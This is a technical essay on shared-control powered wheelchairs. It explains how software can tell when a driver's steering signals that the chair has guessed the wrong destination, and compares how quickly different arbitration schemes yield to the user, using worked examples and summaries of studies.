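Everyone in the robot-arm study could move a joystick fully in any direction throughout an attempt. Many powered wheelchair users can't, so when they don't correct the chair, that is only weak evidence that it is heading for the right place.

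Weakness limits how far a driver can outweigh the software, as in the corridor example, and that limit can change during the day. One participant in the hidden-operator study, who had Parkinson's disease, said he had no choice but to take the automatic mode to the dining room when his symptoms made movement hard, though at other times he wanted to drive himself. Another said she would use the automatic mode when she was tired or sore. People like these hand over the driving when they are least able to correct a mistake.

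Cognitive impairment can stop a driver from noticing the chair's mistake. A participant who was often disoriented told Viswanathan and colleagues that "anything is helpful when you don't know what you're doing", but she still insisted on deciding where the chair went. A driver who forgets where they were going may also resist a chair that is heading for the right place, and the joystick input alone looks the same as when the chair is wrong.

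New drivers may have had little practice resisting the chair. *Powered wheelchair skills training for older adults with cognitive impairment* (2019), a University of British Columbia thesis, concludes that shared control lets these learners train safely without making errors, and that they felt safe doing so. That is a good reason to use it in lessons, but it doesn't show that they would know what to do if a chair later steered them to the wrong room.

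The type of control can also rule out some responses. A sip-and-puff user cannot push harder on a joystick, and doing nothing won't stop a latched chair, which keeps moving without continued input.

This matters for any software that treats a quiet joystick as agreement. In the repaired user model, each cycle without a correction is four-to-one evidence for the chair's guess. But a driver who is too weak or tired to object leaves the chair alone equally often whether it is right or wrong, so their lack of correction is not evidence for either. If the software keeps the four-to-one figure for this driver, five quiet cycles, or 1.5 seconds, take it from even odds to about 1,000 to 1 in favour of whichever door it is steering toward.

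Some research on shared control goes further and tries to get people to give in. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that guides a person toward a more effective strategy, sometimes against the person's preference, while trying to keep their trust. That can be reasonable when the robot and the person share a goal and the robot has a better way to reach it, such as a wider route to the same door. But if a wheelchair has the wrong destination, a driver who lacks the strength to object would produce much the same inputs as one who is happy to adapt, and a robot that estimates how readily people adapt could mistake the first driver for the second.

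## Telling from the user's steering that the chair is wrong

Software can't assume that a user who isn't moving the joystick agrees with the chair's destination, but it can test whether the user's inputs are objections. Such a test can miss a conflict and leave the chair heading for the wrong place, or raise a false alarm when the destination was right. A more sensitive test misses fewer conflicts but raises more false alarms.

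A separate test can help even though the belief already changes when the user objects. The belief changes slowly if the software doesn't allow for a changed goal, and it can't shift to a noticeboard if the software's list of destinations contains only two doors. A test can also show that the software's guess is wrong before the software has a better one.

### Counting pushes toward the other door

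Suppose the software is steering toward door A, and an alarm goes off when three inputs in a row point to door B. If the user still wants A, each input has a 0.2 probability of pointing to B, so the probability that any given three inputs in a row all point to B is 0.2³, or 0.008. If the user has changed their mind and pushes steadily toward B, the alarm goes off after 0.9 seconds, when the chair has travelled 45 centimetres.

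The software takes 200 inputs a minute. Each new run has to follow an input that did not point to B, which has a probability of 0.8, and the run itself has a probability of 0.008, so the software raises 200 × 0.8 × 0.008, or about 1.3, false alarms a minute. Waiting for a fourth input reduces that to about one every four minutes. Both figures assume that slips are independent.

The 0.9 seconds is also a best case. In the corridor's user model, someone who wants B steers toward it in six inputs out of ten, so their first three inputs all point to B only about one time in five. Getting three in a row takes nine inputs on average, or 2.7 seconds. The rule discards evidence, because a single input toward neither door resets the count to zero.

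A running score makes better use of the inputs. It goes up by one for each input toward B and down by one for each input toward A, but never below zero, and the alarm goes off when the score reaches a set level. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum test. Because the score can't go below zero, a long drive toward A doesn't delay the alarm the way it delays a change in the chair's belief. The table compares the rules, again using invented numbers and assuming that slips are independent.

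| Alarm rule | Fastest alarm | Average delay after a real change | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in a row | 0.9 s | 2.7 s | 47 s |
| 4 in a row | 1.2 s | 5.0 s | 3.9 min |
| Score of 4 | 1.2 s | 2.6 s | 1.5 min |
| Score of 5 | 1.5 s | 3.4 s | 4.5 min |

A score of 5 gives slightly fewer false alarms than four in a row, and on average it detects a change 1.6 seconds sooner, so the chair travels 80 centimetres less before detection. A real driver's change of destination may be easier to detect than in the model, because drivers who see the chair turning the wrong way have a reason to push harder and more consistently. If nine inputs in ten pointed to B, getting three in a row would take only 1.1 seconds on average.

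Most alarms may still be false, because real changes of mind are rare. If the user changes destination once in ten minutes of driving, the three-in-a-row rule gives about thirteen false alarms for each real change. With a score of 5, about one alarm in three is real.

For a driver with tremor, the same test is much weaker. If 45 in 100 inputs point to the intended door and 35 to the other, setting the alarm at a score of 5 gives a false alarm every 19 seconds. Raising it to 12 brings that back to about one every four minutes, but the chair takes 26 seconds on average to detect a real change, during which it would travel 13 metres. For this driver, the direction of the pushes alone can't give a useful alarm.

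### The gap between the command and the motion

The software can also measure how far the chair departs from what the user asks. Loke and colleagues treat the user's command and the modified one as arrows on the joystick's plane. They measure heading disagreement as the angle between the arrows and size disagreement as the percentage difference in their lengths.

Even with the assistance off, the gap averaged 6.02 degrees in heading (standard deviation 4.08) and 11.2% in size (standard deviation 6.3%). Loke and colleagues took these baselines from the command the chair finally executed, a slightly later point than in the assisted runs. A designer might set an alarm at two standard deviations above the average, about 14 degrees in heading and 24% in size. That is only a starting point, since an average over four people may hide large differences between them.

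Suppose the user in the corridor pushes the joystick 30 degrees left of straight ahead, and the software's command is equally strong but 30 degrees to the right. If the software controls 70% of the steering, the blended command points 13 degrees to the right. The heading disagreement is 43 degrees, three times the alarm level. The blended command is only 11% smaller than the user's, which is a normal difference, so a test based on size alone would miss the conflict.

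A collision veto can produce the opposite pattern. If the chair halves its speed near a trolley but keeps its heading, the size disagreement is 50% and the heading disagreement is zero.

The heading gap depends on both the conflict and the software's share of the steering. It passes 14 degrees only when that share is just over a quarter or more. At the 10% share that Fu and colleagues used on their robot arm, the gap is 5 degrees, which is below the baseline. Missing the conflict in that case is acceptable, because a chair that departs so little from the user's command is easy to correct.

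False alarms are the bigger problem. Loke and colleagues asked four wheelchair users to attend five sessions in a hospital while physical therapy went on around them. The tasks included weaving between obstacles, going through doorways, parking beside a bed and driving on ramps. In the driving sessions, participants did each task with no assistance, with LUCI, and with LUCI plus REACT, the algorithm that redirects the chair. The researchers counted collisions, drop-offs and emergency stops as safety incidents, and clinical experts scored how well each person did the tasks. The driver who used a head array completed only one driving session because the research chair could not meet his seating needs, so the totals cover the other three drivers.

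| Participant | Incidents: no help / LUCI / LUCI + REACT | Skill score out of 100: no help / LUCI / LUCI + REACT |
|---|---|---|
| Man of 65 with ALS (a disease that progressively weakens the muscles), joystick | 3 / 3 / 2 | 91.3 / 92.4 / 90.2 |
| Man of 64 with tetraplegia, sip-and-puff | 16 / 9 / 3 | 84.0 / 88.9 / 96.0 |
| Man of 29 with cerebral palsy, joystick | 33 / 4 / 7 | 49.3 / 84.0 / 78.7 |

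Disagreement was generally above the baseline for everyone under both kinds of assistance. LUCI with REACT gave slightly larger gaps in heading than LUCI alone, and similar gaps in size. Yet the two men who drove worst without help had far fewer incidents with it. The man with cerebral palsy rated his comfort at 2 or 3 out of 7 without help and 6 or 7 with LUCI and REACT. Loke and colleagues note that disagreement might frustrate users, but that their participants often found the changes to their commands helpful.

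An alarm based on the gap alone would therefore have gone off during some of the most useful help. REACT doesn't guess a destination, so a wrong guess cannot have caused any of the disagreement in this study. The researchers expect more disagreement in reversing and precision tasks, where dense obstacles and a blocked view give the assistance more reason to intervene. A chair that needs to detect goal conflicts would do better to compare the user's command with the blended command before the safety limits change it. This would exclude disagreement caused by the safety limits and leave the disagreement caused by the guessed destination.

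Even so, a single slip can produce a gap of 43 degrees. The gap measures how strongly the software is overruling the user at that moment, but it takes further inputs to tell whether the user meant the push.

### Whether the belief still fits the steering

Some software, such as the Leuven group's in 2009, makes no allowance for a changed goal when it calculates its belief about the destination. It could keep that calculation and add a separate test for a change. The Kullback-Leibler distance suits such a test, and it appears in the title of Demeester and Hüntemann's *Detecting User Intention Changes Using the Kullback-Leibler Distance*, a paper listed in dblp's *AAAI Fall Symposia 2016* (2016).

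The Kullback-Leibler distance measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. Dasu, Krishnan and colleagues, in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Changes in Multi-Dimensional Data Streams*, use it to detect when the process that generates a stream of data has changed. For observed proportions P and predicted proportions Q it is

distance = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over every kind of input x. It is zero when the two match exactly.

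The following corridor version is an illustration, not Demeester and Hüntemann's own procedure. The software rates door A as almost certainly the user's destination, so it predicts that six in ten inputs will point toward A, two toward B and two toward neither. It compares this prediction with the last ten inputs.

| Last ten inputs: A / B / neither | Distance from the prediction |
|---|---|
| 5 / 3 / 2 | 0.03 |
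| 4 / 4 / 2 | 0.12 |
| 2 / 6 / 2 | 0.44 |
| 1 / 1 / 8 | 0.86 |
| 10 / 0 / 0 | 0.51 |

In the fourth row, the user is heading to the noticeboard. A score that counts pushes toward B would stay near zero on that trip, but the distance is the largest in the table. The test needs no alternative goal for comparison, so it is useful when the destination is missing from the list.

The distance also increases with harmless differences. In the last row, it is greater for a user who steers steadily toward A than for one who has switched to B, because the model predicted some slips and the steady user made none. An alarm level of 0.4 would interrupt the best drivers. The designer has to add a second condition, such as that inputs toward A have become rarer than the model predicts, or use a model that fits the driver more closely.

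The delay depends on how many inputs the software compares. A window of ten inputs takes three seconds to fill. If the user switches to B and makes the typical mix of inputs, half the window still holds old inputs after 1.5 seconds, and the distance is about 0.12. It reaches 0.44 only after three seconds, when all ten inputs are new and the chair has travelled 1.5 metres. A window of five would respond faster, but a few slips would then fill much of it.

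### Torque at the hand

On a joystick with motors in its base, the software can push the stick toward its preferred course, and the user can feel this and push back. If the motors push right and the user pushes left equally hard, the stick stays in the centre. Software that reads only the stick's position then records no steering to either side, even though the user is resisting the software's course.

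Nguyen, Sentouh and colleagues (2023), in *Model-based shared control approach for a power wheelchair driving assistance system*, detect this kind of conflict without a force sensor. They estimate the torque (turning force) of the hand from the angle of the stick. While the stick is still, the relation is simple:

hand torque = stiffness × angle of the stick − motor torque

The software sets the motor torque, so it can use that value to calculate how hard the user is pushing the stick. When the stick is still and centred, the hand must be pushing as hard as the motor in the opposite direction. When the stick is moving, the calculation also includes the stick's inertia and damping.

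The system steers around obstacles when it predicts a collision within 1 to 1.5 seconds. It reports a conflict if the user's hand and the motor push in opposite directions, and their torques differ by more than a set threshold, for longer than a set time. It then stops steering along its own path and goes back to supporting the user's course.

When the user and the motor push in opposite directions, the difference between their torques is the sum of their sizes. If the threshold is 1.0, in arbitrary units, and the motor pushes right at 0.9, a leftward push of just over 0.1 counts as a conflict. If the motor pushes at only 0.2, the user needs more than 0.8. The test is therefore most sensitive when the assistance is strongest, which helps a weak driver. But a heavy or stiff hand that merely drags on the stick can also exceed the threshold, and the time limit would not filter this out because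 a stiff hand doesn't let go.

The paper also states the torque condition for both the forward and sideways directions. If the difference has to exceed the threshold in both at once, a driver who accepts the chair's speed but objects to the turn would never set off the alarm. This would happen when the chair takes someone to the wrong door at a comfortable speed, so a chair that guesses destinations should test the sideways direction alone.

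Nguyen and colleagues tested their system with a real motorised joystick and a virtual wheelchair. In ordinary driving, the participant supplied about half as much torque with the assistance as without it. The researchers fitted the model of the hand and joystick to four recorded drives. The estimate depends on that model, so if a driver's arm stiffened during the day, the model would need refitting, or the software could register the stiffness as a push.

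The conflicts in this system were also about the way round an obstacle, and nobody tested whether the torque reveals that the chair is heading for the wrong room. *Estimating powered wheelchair driver intentions more accurately using force feedback information* found that force measured at the joystick was a less accurate guide to the driver's plan than the velocity commanded with it, but that the two together were more accurate than either alone. Torque is therefore worth adding to the count of pushes, but would be a poor replacement for it.

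### Stops, restarts and reversals

Some users object by letting go of the control, waiting, and trying again, or by backing away from the doorway. The nearest thing to a measure of this on a real wheelchair is the bout count in the study by Loke and colleagues. A bout begins when the user moves the control past a threshold and ends when it returns to neutral. Loke and colleagues take a low count as a sign of fewer large corrections.

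They counted bouts after each task to compare kinds of assistance, and did not use them as an alarm. An alarm would need a baseline of what is normal for the driver. Stops come in clusters, so several in a row are weaker evidence of trouble than they would be if stops were independent. If they were independent, a driver who usually stops and restarts once a minute would restart three times in only about one ten-second stretch out of 1,500, and three restarts would be a strong sign of trouble. But a driver who meets a group of people in the corridor may stop three times in ten seconds without disagreeing with the chair.

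The normal rate also shifts from day to day. In tasks repeated at every visit, the two joystick drivers in the table varied noticeably between visits, even with the same kind of assistance. If Loke and colleagues had set a threshold for either man on his first visit, it might have been wrong on his third.

Reversing is better evidence of a wrong guess on some chairs than on others. On Carlson and Demiris's 2008 chair, backing out was the only way to leave a doorway once the software had committed to it, so a reversal there would have been good evidence. On other chairs, people also reverse to line up with a door or to leave a lift. Some drivers can hardly reverse at all. Loke and colleagues left out most of the reversing tasks for the sip-and-puff driver because sustained reversing with that control was not reasonable.

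Stops and reversals are also late signs of a conflict. Three restarts take several seconds, and a user may have to reach the wrong door before backing away from it. But these signs require neither a user model nor a list of destinations, so they can still reveal a conflict when the other tests rest on wrong assumptions.

### An objection or a slip

All of these tests have to separate a deliberate push from one the user did not intend. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, model the difference explicitly. They distinguish the action that the user wants from the robot, the physical movement that the user means to make on the control, and the movement that the control registers. Someone who wants to go forward may mean to give a soft puff and produce a hard one. The software sees only the hard puff and works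 backward:

P(action | registered) = η · P(action) · Σ P(registered | intended) · P(intended | action)

The sum runs over all the movements the user might have intended, and η again makes the results add up to 1. P(registered | intended) describes the user's slips, and P(intended | action) describes how well the user remembers which movement does what. P(action) is the software's estimate, before the input arrives, of what the user wants to do next.

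Gopinath and colleagues tested how well each person knew the controls by showing them an action and asking which sip or puff would produce it. They measured each person's slips by displaying a command such as "Soft Puff" and recording the input the system received.

Software can then step in when the most probable intended movement differs from the registered one and the uncertainty is low enough. The researchers measured the uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Filtering assistance blocks the suspected slip, while corrective assistance replaces it with the most probable intended movement. If the uncertainty is too high, the input passes through unchanged.

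Ten people used a sip-and-puff tube to steer a simulated robot, a point on a screen, along set paths. The tube could move the robot in only one dimension at a time, so participants also had to use it to switch dimensions. With corrective assistance they finished sooner, succeeded more often and reported a lower workload. Trials were longest with filtering, apparently because people whose input had no effect had to stop and think about what the right one was. In successful trials, people made the minimum of five switches with either kind of assistance and up to three times as many without it.

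In this experiment the software knew the path and the goal, so its P(action) was right, but in a goal conflict P(action) is wrong. Suppose the corridor software gives a 96% probability that the user wants to turn right toward door B, but the user wants A and pushes left. Suppose also that this user pushes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in the opposite direction 20% of the time. The software then calculates that the push is six times as likely to be a slip (0.96 × 0.2) as a real left turn (0.04 × 0.8). Filtering would block the push, and corrective assistance would turn the chair right.

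The model also evaluates each moment separately. As long as P(action) stays the same, the tenth push to the left gets the same result as the first, even though a driver with this hand would slip ten times in a row only about once in ten million tries.

To detect conflicts, a designer should therefore keep the part of the model that describes the person's slips and leave out the belief about the destination. The alarm then depends on how rarely this driver would produce such a run of inputs by accident. For a driver who slips twice in ten inputs, the probability of three slips in a row is 0.008. For one who slips 35 times in 100, it is 0.043, so the alarm needs a higher threshold.

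Tremor, spasm and single slips affect the inputs differently. A single slip adds one to the running score, and the next few deliberate inputs remove it. A tremor that swings evenly to both sides largely cancels out. It also keeps resetting the clock in the hand-torque test, which requires the direction to stay the same for a set time.

Spasms are difficult because, like the sleeve that caught the joystick, they push one way for many inputs in a row, and after 1.5 seconds the score reaches 5. A test in which the user follows single prompts, like the one for the sip-and-puff tube, would probably not capture this, so the designer needs recordings of how long the person's spasms last. If nine in ten are over within 1.5 seconds, an alarm that waits for two seconds of steady opposition won't go off for most of them, but at corridor speed the chair will travel a metre before it reacts to a real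 objection.

Timing can also help distinguish an objection from a spasm. A user who objects starts pushing after the chair has begun to turn the wrong way, and eases off as it corrects its course. A spasm is unlikely to follow the chair's movements so closely, although a sudden turn might set one off. The software has the start time of each turn, so it could give more weight to pushes that start shortly afterwards and less to those that start before. None of the studies described here tests this on a wheelchair.

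The software can also run the test only when a conflict would matter. While it controls less than a quarter of the steering, the user in the corridor can overrule it without much effort, and an alarm would only interrupt them. If its share is higher than that for half of the driving time, testing only during that half would halve the false alarms, and the user could still correct the skipped conflicts by hand.

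## How quickly each way of sharing control gives in to the user

An alarm for goal conflicts is most useful on a chair that would otherwise keep turning the wrong way. Some chairs reverse the turn after a single push, while on others the user can't push hard enough to reverse it at all, mostly because their arbitration rules differ. One way to compare these rules is by yield time, the time from the user's first corrective input until the chair turns the way the user asks.

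None of the wheelchair studies described here reports a measured yield time, so every yield time below is calculated from a scheme's formula and the numbers invented for the corridor.

### One test for every scheme

The user has made twelve inputs toward door A, and the chair is turning left toward it at 0.4 radians per second, or about 23 degrees per second. The user then decides to go to door B and steers right at 0.6 radians per second, or about 34 degrees per second. The software still favours A and continues to command the left turn. It reads the control every 0.3 seconds, so no scheme's yield time can be shorter than that.

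The test ignores the motors' response time, which can be long on a real chair. Carlson and Demiris's chair took about two seconds to reach full speed, and some participants in Xu and colleagues' study noticed a delay between moving the joystick and feeling the chair respond. On such a chair, the motor delay could be larger than the differences between the faster schemes.

In a plain blend, where b is the software's share of the steering, the chair turns toward A at

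0.4b − 0.6(1 − b) = b − 0.6

radians per second. A negative result means that it turns toward B. If b is below 0.6, the chair therefore yields on the first input. If b is fixed at 0.7, it keeps turning toward A at 0.10 radians per second, however long the user holds the joystick to the right.

The user can then steer harder or wait for the software to change its target. Steering harder turns the chair right only if the user commands more than 0.93 radians per second. If the software updates its belief from the steering, door B becomes the most likely target after 1.2 seconds when the software assumes a 1% chance that the goal changes at each input, and after 3.9 seconds when it assumes the goal never changes. If the user picked door A on a screen before setting off, steering may never change the target.

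The software's share has to be below the user's turning rate divided by the sum of both turning rates, so a weaker user needs a lower limit than 0.6.

A chair that yields quickly can still turn slowly. At a share of 0.5, it yields on the user's first input but turns right at 0.1 radians per second. If the software kept its target, a 30-degree turn would take more than five seconds, compared with 0.9 seconds for a user steering alone.

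### When the share depends on belief

Suppose the software's share of control is 0.8 times the gap between the probabilities of A and B. The share drops below 0.6 when the gap drops below 0.75, which happens when the odds for A fall below 7 to 1.

With a 1% chance of a changed goal, the odds for A start at 198 to 1. The first input toward B lowers them to 22 and the second to 6, so the chair yields after 0.6 seconds and 0.3 metres, having turned another 9 degrees toward A. If the software assumes that the goal never changes, the odds start at 531,441 to 1 and fall below 7 only on the eleventh input. That takes 3.3 seconds and 1.65 metres, and the chair turns another 37 degrees toward A.

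In both cases the chair yields to the user while the software still rates A as more likely than B. In the faster case, A is still rated six times as likely as B after the second input, but the software's confidence has dropped enough for the user's input to outweigh its prediction.

A lower maximum share would make the estimator matter much less. If the designer multiplies the gap by 0.5 instead of 0.8, the share can never reach 0.6, and this user can always reverse the turn on the first input. A weaker user would need an even lower maximum. Lowering the maximum also limits how much the software can help with steering when its guess is right.

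### When the share depends on efficiency or distance

*Shared control for wheelchairs* (Hauert, 2011) describes a wheelchair controller developed by Cristina Urdiales and colleagues. The software calculates a command that steers the chair toward a goal and away from obstacles, then weights that command and the user's command by how efficient the robot and the user are at the task.

The simplest formula for such a rule is

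u = (E_user · u_user + E_software · u_software) / (E_user + E_software)

where each E is an efficiency score between 0 and 1. In the corridor test, the chair yields if the user's score is more than two thirds of the software's. If the software scores 0.9, the user needs more than 0.6.

The result depends on what the score measures. If it rewards progress toward the software's goal, a turn toward B scores badly because it leads away from A. A user with a score of 0.5 would still be turning left, at 0.04 radians per second. Continuing to push doesn't help, because the score depends on the quality of the command, not how long the user holds it. If the score covers only safety and smoothness, a turn toward B across open floor can score well, and the chair yields on the first input.

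Thirty people with cognitive and physical disabilities tested the controller in a rehabilitation hospital. They drove through a door, along a hallway and back, or just along a hallway. Hauert reports that all of them completed the task without a collision. Performance became more equal between people with different disabilities, which suggests that the weights adapted to the driver. Hauert describes no run in which the chair's goal differed from the user's.

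Other controllers set the share by the distance to danger. Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues, in *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*, used such a blend as a comparison for their own method. The software's share was

b = e^(−C · clearance)

where clearance is the distance to an obstacle, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and C is a constant. With C at 5, the share falls below 0.6 once the clearance passes 0.10. In the middle of the corridor the user can reverse the turn at once. Close to a door frame the software takes over most of the steering, and the user may be unable to turn away from the wrong door.

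Narayanan and colleagues also use distance to danger, but they allow separate shares of control for speed and turning. The software can then slow the chair near a person while the user keeps control of its direction. If the software has the same high share of control over turning, the user's objection has little effect in a narrow doorway.

### Choosing the motion with the lowest expected cost

Instead of setting a share, Ghorbel, Pineau and colleagues, in *A decision-theoretic approach for the collaborative control of a smart wheelchair*, have the software compare the costs of possible motions. They adapted the method of Javdani and colleagues from robot arms to the SmartWheeler, a commercial powered wheelchair with added sensors and a computer. For each motion a, the software calculates

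Q(a) = Σ P(g) · Q_g(a)

Here P(g) is the probability of goal g, and Q_g(a) is the expected cost of making motion a and then continuing to g. The sum runs over all goals, and the software picks the motion with the lowest total. Q_g includes the squared difference between the motion and the user's command, so a large departure from the command adds a lot to the cost.

An exact solution would have to plan for everything the software might learn from later inputs. That is too slow for a moving chair, so both groups use a shortcut called hindsight optimisation. It assumes that the uncertainty about the goal will disappear after the next motion, so the software only has to solve the problem once for each possible goal. The drawback is that this method gives no value to finding out what the user wants, so the chair won't slow down before the two doors to gather more inputs. The cooking robot of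 Ghose and colleagues, by contrast, would choose steps that make the person's goal clearer.

For the corridor test, suppose that each radian turned toward a door saves a fixed amount of cost. This is a fair approximation at a distance, because Ghorbel and colleagues charge a constant cost per step until the chair is close to its target. Write the saving as 2k. If a is the turning rate toward B, the part of the cost that depends on a is

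2k · a · (P(A) − P(B)) + (0.6 − a)²

and it is lowest at

a = 0.6 − k · (P(A) − P(B))

The constant k is the strength of the pull toward a goal the software is certain of. The chair was turning toward A at 0.4 radians per second. A k of 0.4 would produce that turn with the joystick pointing straight ahead, so this example uses that value. With this k, the chair turns toward B at 0.2 radians per second as soon as it reads the first input, even if the software is certain of A.

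This method adds the software's pull to the user's full command, whereas a blend with a high software share reduces the command to a fraction. A user who can steer harder than the pull always gets the right direction at once. A user who can manage only 0.3 radians per second must wait until the gap between the probabilities falls below 0.75, which takes 0.6 seconds if the estimator allows for a changed goal and 3.3 seconds if it doesn't.

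The estimator that Ghorbel and colleagues describe assumes a known set of goals, and a motion changes the chair's position but never the goal. It computes its belief about the goal from the user's inputs over a period of time, so it can discard some old inputs if that period is short and moves along with the chair. If the period covered only the latest twelve inputs, each push toward B would add evidence for B and drop an old input toward A. The weak user would then get the right turn after 1.8 seconds.

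Ghorbel and colleagues also give each goal several intermediate targets, such as points on either side of an obstacle, and the chair follows the best-scoring route among them. A user who wants to pass a pillar on the other side can therefore change the chair's path without changing its estimate of the destination. This removes one kind of disagreement, but it doesn't help a user who wants to go to another room.

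The researchers tested the system with eight people from the university community who had never used the chair. Each person did ten tasks from the Wheelchair Skills Test, such as passing through a one-metre-wide door, while solving addition problems. Half trained with shared control and half with the joystick alone, and everyone then did the tasks in both modes.

| Measured average | Joystick alone | Shared control |
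|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 2.25 | 0 |
| Addition problems answered per minute | 12.7 | 14.8 |
| Share of driving time spent on the problems | 87.8% | 94.6% |
| Fastest possible time as a share of actual time | 41.1% | 36.8% |

With shared control, people had more attention left for the arithmetic, but most drove more slowly. They mildly preferred the joystick alone, mainly because it was faster, and also felt more in control with it. The drop in collisions may come largely from a separate function that works whatever the goal. It predicts where the current command would take the chair and slows it before an obstacle.

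In another part of the study, users drove to one of four listed goals at a time, and the software predicted the goal correctly in the cases shown. Nobody had to abandon a goal halfway. Some participants asked for the chair to explain its choices, especially when it picked a goal or direction different from their command.

### Picking one safe motion instead of an average

Ezeh and colleagues take a different approach, based on a method by Pete Trautman, a member of the group. They calculate a joint probability for what the user intends and what the software's path planner would do:

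p(user, planner) = agreement × p(user) × p(planner)

The software finds the pair of motions with the highest joint probability, one for the user and one for the planner, and carries out the planner's motion. The chair therefore always makes a motion that the planner considers safe. It never makes an average of the two, which could be unsafe even if each motion were safe on its own.

The agreement term falls as the two motions move apart:

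agreement = exp(−(u_user − u_planner)² / 2γ)

A larger γ allows a greater difference between the user's command and the planner's. In the corridor test, suppose the planner has two safe options, a left turn toward A and a right turn toward B, both at 0.4 radians per second. The user commands a right turn at 0.6, which differs from the turn toward A by 1.0 and from the turn toward B by 0.2. The agreement term is therefore e^(0.48/γ) times as large for B as for A, or about 11 times if γ is 0.2. The chair turns right unless the planner rates the turn toward A more than 11 times as highly as the turn toward B.

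Ezeh and colleagues place the planner's goal one metre away in the direction of the user's latest command, rather than inferring a distant destination. The first push to the right moves the goal to the right, so the chair yields on the first input if it has a safe way to turn. If the planner instead took its ratings from the belief in the corridor example, the chair would yield after 0.6 seconds with the 1% allowance for a changed goal, and after 3.0 seconds without it.

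The p(user) term allows for inaccurate input. Ezeh and colleagues treat a joystick command as exact, but for a turn on a coarser control they spread the probability around the command with a variance σ². Working through the formula shows that this variance adds to γ. If σ² is also 0.2, the factor of 11 falls to about 3.3, and the belief-based version would take 0.9 or 3.3 seconds to yield. A larger σ² therefore gives the planner's own preference more influence over the motion.

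In a simulator, ten able-bodied people drove with three kinds of control. The joint method and the distance-based blend reduced collisions by similar amounts overall, although the joint method did better on average with sip-and-puff. With a joystick, neither improved driving significantly. The joint method's safety depends on the planner's model of the chair, and some collisions still happened because that model was inaccurate near obstacles.

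### Corrections to a planned path

On the CoNav Chair of Xu and colleagues, the user selects a destination, and the joystick bends the planned path to it:

reference path = w · user's path + (1 − w) · planned path

A controller then follows the reference path while avoiding obstacles. The user's weight w is 1 − e^(−k), where k is the number of recent joystick signals. This formula includes a minus sign that is presumably missing from the original.

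If turning rates average in the same way as paths, the corridor chair yields once w passes 0.4. One signal raises w to 0.63, so the chair yields on the first signal and turns right at 0.23 radians per second. After three signals, w is 0.95 and the user has almost complete control.

But the destination is still A. When the user rests their hand, the signals drop out of the window, w falls back toward zero, and the chair returns to the path to A. A user who wants B has to keep steering or select B on the screen. This works well for going round a puddle on the way to A, but badly for changing the destination if the user can't easily reach the screen.

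The formula counts signals regardless of their direction, so a trembling hand registers as very active driving. Ten small, unintended movements in the window, even in opposite directions, would give practically all of the steering to a user who needs the software's help.

Of the 21 people who tested the chair, 15 preferred the shared mode, six preferred the joystick alone and nobody preferred the fully automatic mode. Some complained that the delayed response made them over-correct. One said, "By the time it responded, I had already adjusted again". The researchers blame the hardware more than the control method, but users feel the total delay. Even if the software yields quickly, the correction can't be steady when the chair responds late and the user has already pushed again.

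### Steering a nearby goal

The user's input can also move the goal itself. *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* (Jiang, Warnell and Stone, 2021) describes a method that needs no list of destinations. An imaginary goal stays two metres from the chair, and the user swings it left or right with the joystick. The software shifts the goal away from obstacles and smooths its movement, and a planner drives the chair toward it.

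In the corridor test, suppose this nearby goal starts 30 degrees (0.52 radians) to the left and the joystick moves it right at 0.6 radians per second. The chair is still turning left at 0.4 radians per second, so the angle between its heading and the goal shrinks by 0.3 radians per cycle. After two cycles, or 0.6 seconds, the goal has crossed to the right of the heading and the chair yields, though the smoothing could add some delay. The yield time depends on how far left the goal was at the start, and earlier inputs toward A matter only if they changed that angle.

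Jiang and colleagues wanted to measure responsiveness, by which they mean that a user's commands change the chair's movement in the way the user wants. Their measure is the Hausdorff distance between the path the user intends and the path the chair takes:

h = max over driven points (distance to the nearest point of the intended path)

If the chair is 80 centimetres from the intended path at its worst moment, the score is 0.8 metres. Lower is better.

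To know the intended path, the researchers drew dots on the floor of a simulated room and asked 20 students to follow them. The software had no information about the dots. The students drove through a doorway with and without two people standing near it, using goal blending and a controller of the Urdiales type. With a clear doorway, the two systems performed about equally. With the people nearby, students stayed significantly closer to the dots and took less time with goal blending. They had to back up 0.12 times on average with goal blending and 2.29 times with the other controller, which often discounted their turn toward the doorway as unsafe.

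The measure shows the size of a detour but not how long the user waited for a correction. A slow chair could take several seconds to respond and still score well because it had hardly moved. The formula also uses only the points the chair reached, so a chair that follows the dots halfway and then stops gets a perfect score. The measure therefore suits tests in which people have to finish the route.

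The researchers' poster, *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy*, gives changing destination on the way as an example of responsiveness. The experiment didn't test this, since everyone had a fixed path from the start. The measure could cover it if the researchers drew a path that headed toward one door and then turned toward the other.

### REACT and the 60-degree limit

REACT doesn't infer a goal, so it has no old goal to give up. Loke and colleagues designed it to pass on the user's command unchanged unless two conditions hold. The command must exceed the LUCI system's speed limit for that direction, averaged over the ten latest readings, and that limit must be low enough to call for a change of direction. How low depends on the chair's speed, so that REACT steps in sooner when the chair is moving faster.

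When both conditions hold, REACT considers 21 headings spread evenly over a 120-degree cone around the user's heading. Each heading's score is 1.25 times its speed limit, which runs from 0 to 100, minus 50 for every radian between it and the user's heading. REACT picks the heading with the highest score and sets the speed to the user's speed or that heading's limit, whichever is lower. It repeats this 40 times a second.

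A heading at the edge of the cone loses about 52 points, but it makes up for this if its speed limit is 42 points higher than the limit in the user's direction. The settings therefore weight safety more heavily than alignment, and the chair can turn quite far from the user's command when the way ahead is blocked.

If the way to B is clear, the corridor chair gives in at the first input and turns at the full 0.6 radians per second. If a trolley blocks door B, which is 30 degrees to the right, and the user points the joystick straight at the door, the cone runs from 90 degrees right to 30 degrees left, with door A on its left edge. If the left side has by far the most room, REACT could then send the chair to door A, which the user is trying to avoid. Pushing the joystick more than 60 degrees to the right rules out every heading to the left.

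The redirection ends when the path clears or the user chooses a safe direction, because no belief about A remains. But because REACT reacts only to what is near the chair, it can't help a user who is tired of steering get to a distant room.

### The yield times side by side

The table gives the derived yield times. Where it gives two, the first assumes a 1% chance that the goal changes at each input, and the second that the goal never changes. Both start after twelve inputs toward A.

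| Scheme | What must change before the chair turns toward B | Derived yield time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
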